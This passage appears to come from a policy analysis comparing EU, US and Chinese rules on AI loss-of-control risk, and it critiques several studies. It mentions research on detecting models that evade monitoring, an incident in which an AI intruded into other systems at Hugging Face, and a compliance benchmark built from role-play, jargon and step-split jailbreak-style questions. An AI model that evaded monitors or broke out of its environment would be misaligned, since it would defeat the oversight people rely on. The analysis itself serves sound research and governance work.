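The gaps are similar but have different origins. Europe's comes largely from a tradition of regulating products when they reach the market. China's arose in 2023, when the government narrowed its draft rules on generative AI to help companies develop the technology. California avoided part of the problem by regulating companies instead of products, but its legislators set the thresholds for harm so high that an intrusion into another company's systems may not count.

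### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers' views on loss of control differ less than the laws do. The best evidence is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which grew out of a conference in April 2025 and has a 2026 edition. The first conference included researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, MIT, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They divided the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment, and their priorities included methods for assessing loss of control.

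This is agreement on substance. Chinese and American researchers who want a reliable way to measure whether a model will evade monitoring mean the same thing by that goal, and each could use the other's results. Chinese scientists also helped to set the priorities, which makes it harder to dismiss the passages on loss of control in China's framework as foreign jargon translated for diplomatic purposes.

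The Consensus, however, is a list of research to be done, written by people who do not govern anyone. They can agree that the world needs better tests without agreeing on what score should stop a release, who should see the results, or whether a regulator may enter a developer's premises. The three legal systems differ on those questions. Agreement on research priorities may be easy because it requires so little of governments.

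The three legal systems now share a name for the risk and a rough description of it, but have no common test or duty to report, which puts them at the second of the five levels of comparison. The incidents could still push them further, because any regulator could ask the Commission's questions about whether a model can break out of its environment, and a technical answer would be as useful in Beijing or Sacramento as in Brussels.

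There is no arrangement so far for sharing the answers. According to Uuk, Virkkunen said in November that incidents like the one at Hugging Face are often international and likely to happen again, and that the EU was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. China is a member of the G20 and the United Nations, but not the G7.

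## Studies that measure how far the rules overlap

Some researchers have tried to measure how much the three legal systems overlap by counting words in official texts, listing the risks mentioned in them, and testing AI models against Chinese and European law together. Their conclusions range from almost no overlap to a good deal of it, partly because they measure different things.

### The case that the three govern different objects

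Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the EU, the United States and China use the same vocabulary but govern AI as different things. They say the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as social infrastructure that the state must keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and conclude that technical adjustments alone cannot align the three regimes.

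Guo and Zhang start from securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a security matter when political actors successfully present it as a threat that needs exceptional measures. They think this has happened to AI in China, the European Union and the United States, and that officials then turned the threat into something they already knew how to handle, such as a product that needs a certificate or a service whose provider answers for its content. Their argument is close to Legrand's view that a rule changes its meaning in a new legal community, but Guo and Zhang try to support theirs with statistics.

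Guo and Zhang collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's 2023 order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program joined phrases such as "high risk" into single units, called tokens, then moved a 15-token window along each text and recorded which terms appeared together. They then drew a network for each jurisdiction, linking terms that appeared in the same window more often than chance would predict.

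Guo and Zhang used two main measures of a term's importance. Degree centrality is the share of the other terms that a term is linked to. The scores are consistent with networks of 50 terms each, so the EU's highest score, 0.367 for "high risk", means links to 18 of the other 49. Eigenvector centrality also takes into account how well connected those linked terms are, which favours terms in a tight cluster. Guo and Zhang interpret degree centrality as showing what a government sees as the problem, and eigenvector centrality as showing how it exercises power.

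In the European network, the terms with the highest eigenvector scores were "conformity assessment", "notified body" and "quality management". In the American network they were "education", "employment" and "finance", and in the Chinese network they concerned generated content and its labels. Guo and Zhang associate the European terms with certification, the American terms with sector-by-sector regulation and the Chinese terms with control of information.

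### What stands next to "safety"

The best-known part of the study concerns the terms found closest to "safety", or to *anquan*, which also means "security". The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a pair that appears together exactly as often as chance predicts:

NPMI = log₂(observed ÷ expected) ÷ −log₂(share of all windows that contain both terms)

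The expected numbers below follow from the published counts and scores.

| Texts | Closest term | Windows with "safety" or *anquan* | Windows with the closest term | Windows with both | Expected by chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 1,626 | 975 | 715 | 213 | 0.517 |
| US | robustness | 280 | 15 | 14 | 2 | 0.383 |
| China | stability | 2,294 | 135 | 128 | 50 | 0.242 |

In the EU texts, "safety" and "health" appeared together in 3.4 times as many windows as expected by chance. The base-2 logarithm of 3.4 is about 1.75, and dividing it by 3.38 gives a score of 0.517. The Chinese score is lower even though 95 percent of the windows with "stability" also contain *anquan*. *Anquan* is so common that many of those windows would contain it anyway, so the three scores do not rank the strength of the associations.

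Guo and Zhang conclude that safety means protection from physical harm in Europe, good engineering in the United States and social order in China. The European result is well supported, since "health" appears 83 times in the texts, although that count may mostly reflect the AI Act's stock phrase about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The finding that Americans understand safety as robustness is very weak because it depends on a single use of the word "robustness". The window moves one token at a time, so one use of a word can fall into 15 windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15. "Reliability", in second place, also appears only once. The European texts use "robustness" 31 times, and it shares 141 windows with "safety", compared with 15 in the American texts.

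The Chinese result depends on about nine uses of "stability", which scores barely higher than "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225). Someone who started from a different theory could have used the same figures to argue that *anquan* is mainly about testing, or about protecting people's rights.

Guo and Zhang also call *anquan* a "super-node" that joins technical terms to political ones, but it has links to 14 other terms, the same number as "safety" has in the European and American networks. Its betweenness, a measure of how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, is 0.051, compared with 0.050 for "safety" in the American network and 0.093 in the European one. "Algorithm" and "research and development" are much more important bridges in the Chinese network than *anquan*. The comparison also favours *anquan* because it covers uses that English divides between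 "safety" and "security".

### Which texts, and what the words can show

The results depend as much on the choice of documents as on the calculations, but Guo and Zhang name only some of the documents. One of the American examples is Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The most frequent American term, "automated system", is typical of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document from October 2022, so the American texts may include that too. If so, the network mainly describes the policy of the Biden administration, which has left office.

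The sector words in the American network may also have a simpler explanation than a market-liberal tradition. According to Chun and colleagues, Biden's order gave more than 100 tasks to over 50 federal bodies, and a document like that has to mention many sectors. "Finance" appears only six times in all the American texts, so a few lists of sensitive fields could have produced the whole cluster.

One document, China's 2025 labelling rules, may also dominate the Chinese result. The five terms with the highest eigenvector scores are "generated and synthetic", "label", "content", "add" and "service provider", which together nearly make up the central sentence of those rules. Labelling is an important Chinese policy, but it is a poor example of an object that only China governs, because the EU and California also require hidden marks on AI-generated content.

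A term's position in a text also does not show how officials apply it. "Notified body" has the second-highest eigenvector score in the European network, yet among the high-risk uses in the AI Act's Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve one. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe ideal governance rather than actual enforcement, and they recommend case studies to check whether the differences persist in daily administration.

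The cases partly support Guo and Zhang's thesis. A Chinese provider's 90 percent score on questions about subversion, discrimination and defamation would be of little use to a European official assessing whether the model could help build a biological weapon. But a company could use one biological-weapons test for both the EU's Code of Practice and its own framework under California's SB 53. The EU also regulates more than one object. Its rules for hiring software follow product law, while its rules for the most capable models resemble California's. In Guo and Zhang's own European network, "general-purpose AI" is linked to 13 terms. Whether two governments regulate the same thing seems to depend on the subject as well as the jurisdiction.

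### Counting shared risks

The most thorough attempt to count shared risks is an older study, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) read eight government policies and 16 company policies line by line, without help from language models. They found 314 distinct risks and grouped them into 45 broader categories. The government policies were the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR; five Chinese documents, including the 2023 Measures on generative AI; and one American document, Biden's executive order.

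The EU's documents covered 23 of the 45 categories, as did China's. The American figure is 20 in one place and 16 in another. The number of categories common to all three is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as seven but then names ten:

- decisions that software makes without a person
- systems that act unsafely on their own
- professional advice, for example on law, medicine or finance
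- unfair conduct in markets
- misrepresentation
- breaches of particular rights
- invasions of privacy
- misuse of sensitive data
- discrimination
- other crimes and unlawful acts

If the three governments had picked 23, 23 and 20 categories at random from 45, about five would have appeared on all three lists (23 × 23 × 20 ÷ 45²). Seven shared categories would be only slightly more than expected by chance, and ten would be nearly twice the expected number. This comparison is crude because governments don't pick risks at random, but it shows how much the paper's inconsistency matters.

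The totals also depend on how the researchers divided the risks. Of the 314 risks, 60 pair a discriminatory activity with one of 20 protected characteristics, such as religion or age, and another 72 pair a privacy violation with a type of data. There are also fewer duties than risks, since only seven of the EU's 23 categories came with mandatory requirements under the AI Act. Many of the others appeared only in recitals, the non-binding explanations at the start of an EU law.

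The count is still useful evidence of where the three systems differed. "Disrupting social order" appeared only in Chinese rules. Only the American order listed harm to workers, such as undue surveillance or worse jobs, and none of the company policies mentioned it. The terms of use of the two Chinese developers in the study, DeepSeek and Baidu, covered more than 90 percent of the risks in China's 2023 Measures, which suggests that lists of risks pass from regulations into company documents.

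Zeng and colleagues intended to update the taxonomy as policies changed. According to *Repository Updates* (2024), it has since become part of a larger collection, the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its inclusion there does not update its comparison of governments. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a newer scheme for auditors, matches China's chatbot standard to only four of its own categories, those with clear equivalents.

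Official lists are hard to compare partly because they follow different principles. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a Chinese framework that separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use, the EU's Code, which names four severe dangers, and an American framework that lists the qualities of a trustworthy system instead of risks.

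The result of a new count would depend heavily on which American rules were used in place of Biden's order. Using SB 53 alone would bring the American list closer to the EU's Code and further from China's rules. Adding state laws on discrimination and privacy would restore much of the overlap that Zeng and colleagues found.

### Sun's case for convergence

Xiaotong Sun's 2026 comparison for the University of Turku includes these state laws, and its conclusion is more optimistic. She finds that all three jurisdictions use risk to decide where to concentrate regulation. The EU sets risk tiers in law. American states focus on harms such as discrimination in employment and housing, while the White House has singled out fraud, non-consensual deepfakes and risks to children. China writes separate rules for deepfakes, human-like AI and generated content.

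The other common element is transparency. Sun includes in this category the EU's model documentation requirements, American states' disclosure laws, China's filing system and labels on AI-generated content. She adds that the scope and execution of these requirements vary significantly.

The EU's tiers depend on a system's use or a model's capabilities, while China's filing duty depends on a service's influence on public opinion. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk in the EU, but California's SB 53 does not cover it, and a Chinese company that uses it only on its own applicants does not need to file. "Transparency" in California means publishing information, but under much of the EU's Code and in a Chinese filing it means reporting to officials. Sun's evidence shows more agreement on how to organise regulation and on some of the harms than on what a company has to prove.

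She also identifies a shared trend toward pragmatism, in which governments delay, soften or narrow rules that prove hard to implement. She warns that this could leave the public less protected. This kind of convergence owes little to legal tradition, since three very different systems made concessions to industry within a few years of one another.

### A benchmark for two legal systems

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models instead of comparing texts. Their benchmark, *EADC* (Evaluation of Advanced and Deep-level Compliance), has 4,435 questions based on nine Chinese and four European legal and policy documents, with none from the United States. The questions cover bias, fairness, privacy and "values", which here means public order and good morals.

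The researchers linked legal duties, prohibited acts and risks in a database. Language models used the database to write questions, and legal experts corrected the questions and gave feedback for the next round. Some questions disguise an unlawful request in jargon or role-play. Others split the request into steps that look harmless, while some depend on context, such as a user who turns out to be a child.

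Each question comes with a list of content that a good answer must include and content that it must avoid. A language model marks each answer, giving up to 60 points for including the required content and up to 40 for avoiding the prohibited content. A bare "I can't help with that" scores 40 because it avoids everything prohibited but does not explain the problem.

| Model | Developer's home | Score |
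|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | United States | 79.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | United States | 78.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 72.9 |
| Human legal experts, on a 2 percent sample | – | 72.8 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | China | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 55.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 32.9 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 32.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 21.5 |

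These ten rows are from a test of 24 models. The published scores for GPT 5.5 contain an error somewhere, because the formula gives 90.7 for its results on required and prohibited points rather than the overall score listed. It ranks first either way.

A developer's home country does not determine how well its models score. American models lead a test based entirely on Chinese and European law, while DeepSeek and Mistral would have done better by refusing every question. Earlier DeepSeek models refused many requests about Chinese politics, so a company can evidently train a model to follow one part of Chinese law without making it good at recognising breaches of another. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 65 on disguised questions about values but only 8 on those about fairness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn general moral principles from ordinary text but rarely learn what the law requires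 on fairness.

The benchmark cannot show whether Chinese and European law agree. All four sample questions in the paper cite both and have a single model answer, and the results are not scored separately by jurisdiction. One sample concerns a food-delivery platform that wants to predict customers' health or beliefs from face-recognition payment records. One answer works because both systems restrict this, whereas a question about organising a petition against the government would need two. At most, the benchmark shows that lawyers can write a common answer to many questions about privacy, discrimination and deception. These are among the categories that Zeng and colleagues found on all three lists.

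The quality of the questions is also a concern, since one sample confuses insurance with recruitment by asking how to use a person's previous salary in an insurance pricing system to lower a "candidate score". Zhang and colleagues checked the automated marker against human marks on only 36 answers, all written by a legal expert rather than by the models under test. The benchmark tests whether a model recognises a legal problem in conversation, so it provides weaker evidence of what an agent would do with access to a company's files.

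### Aligning a model with the law itself

A developer could respond by training its model to obey the law directly, as Kolt and colleagues propose. They distinguish three ways of using law. A model could follow the content of legal rules, for example by refusing to make fraudulent claims in an advertisement. It could use judges' methods to interpret vague instructions such as "respect privacy". Or developers could copy legal relationships, so that an AI assistant would owe its user something like an agent's loyalty to a client. Only the first of these commits a developer to particular statutes, and so requires it to choose which country's to follow.

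Suppose a user in Berlin asks a Chinese company's model to draft a petition against a Chinese government policy and send it to friends in Shanghai. The model runs on a server in Virginia. The petition is lawful in Germany and the United States, but in China it might count as undermining social stability. German law may apply because of where the user is, American law because of where the server is, and Chinese law because of where the developer and the recipients are. The developer's location does not settle what Chinese law requires, because the 2023 Measures do not cover services offered only abroad.

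Kolt and colleagues suggest that a model could infer the jurisdiction from location data, information about the user and contracts, then look up that place's law in a regularly updated database. But location data can be wrong, and users can hide their location. More fundamentally, lawyers have no neutral rule for choosing between countries' laws. In a private dispute, each country's courts apply their own rules on which law governs, and they do so after the event, when both sides have presented the facts. A model would have to determine which law applies before sending the petition.

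The AI Act covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU, wherever the provider is based, according to Chun and colleagues. A Chinese company can therefore be subject to both European and Chinese rules for the same product, without being able to choose between them.

Following the strictest law would be simple, and it would do little harm for fraud or hidden discrimination. But for political speech, it would impose the limits that apply in Shanghai on the user in Berlin. Following the law of the user's location would protect the user in Berlin, but it would also make the model enforce censorship against a user in Shanghai.

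Kolt and colleagues accept that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and they suggest international human rights as one possible standard for identifying unjust laws. They also warn that a model which chooses which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law. If a developer decided that China's limits on political speech violated human rights, the model's behaviour would again depend on the developer's own judgement, which Kolt and colleagues wanted public law to replace. If the developer left the decision to each government, the model would enforce whatever prohibitions that government set.

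The proposal is most practical for acts that all three systems prohibit, such as fraud, theft and deliberately breaking into someone else's computers. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with law as a "lower bound" for safe behaviour, and for these acts a model could comply without first choosing a jurisdiction. A model that reliably complied would have stayed out of Hugging Face's systems, wherever the servers were.
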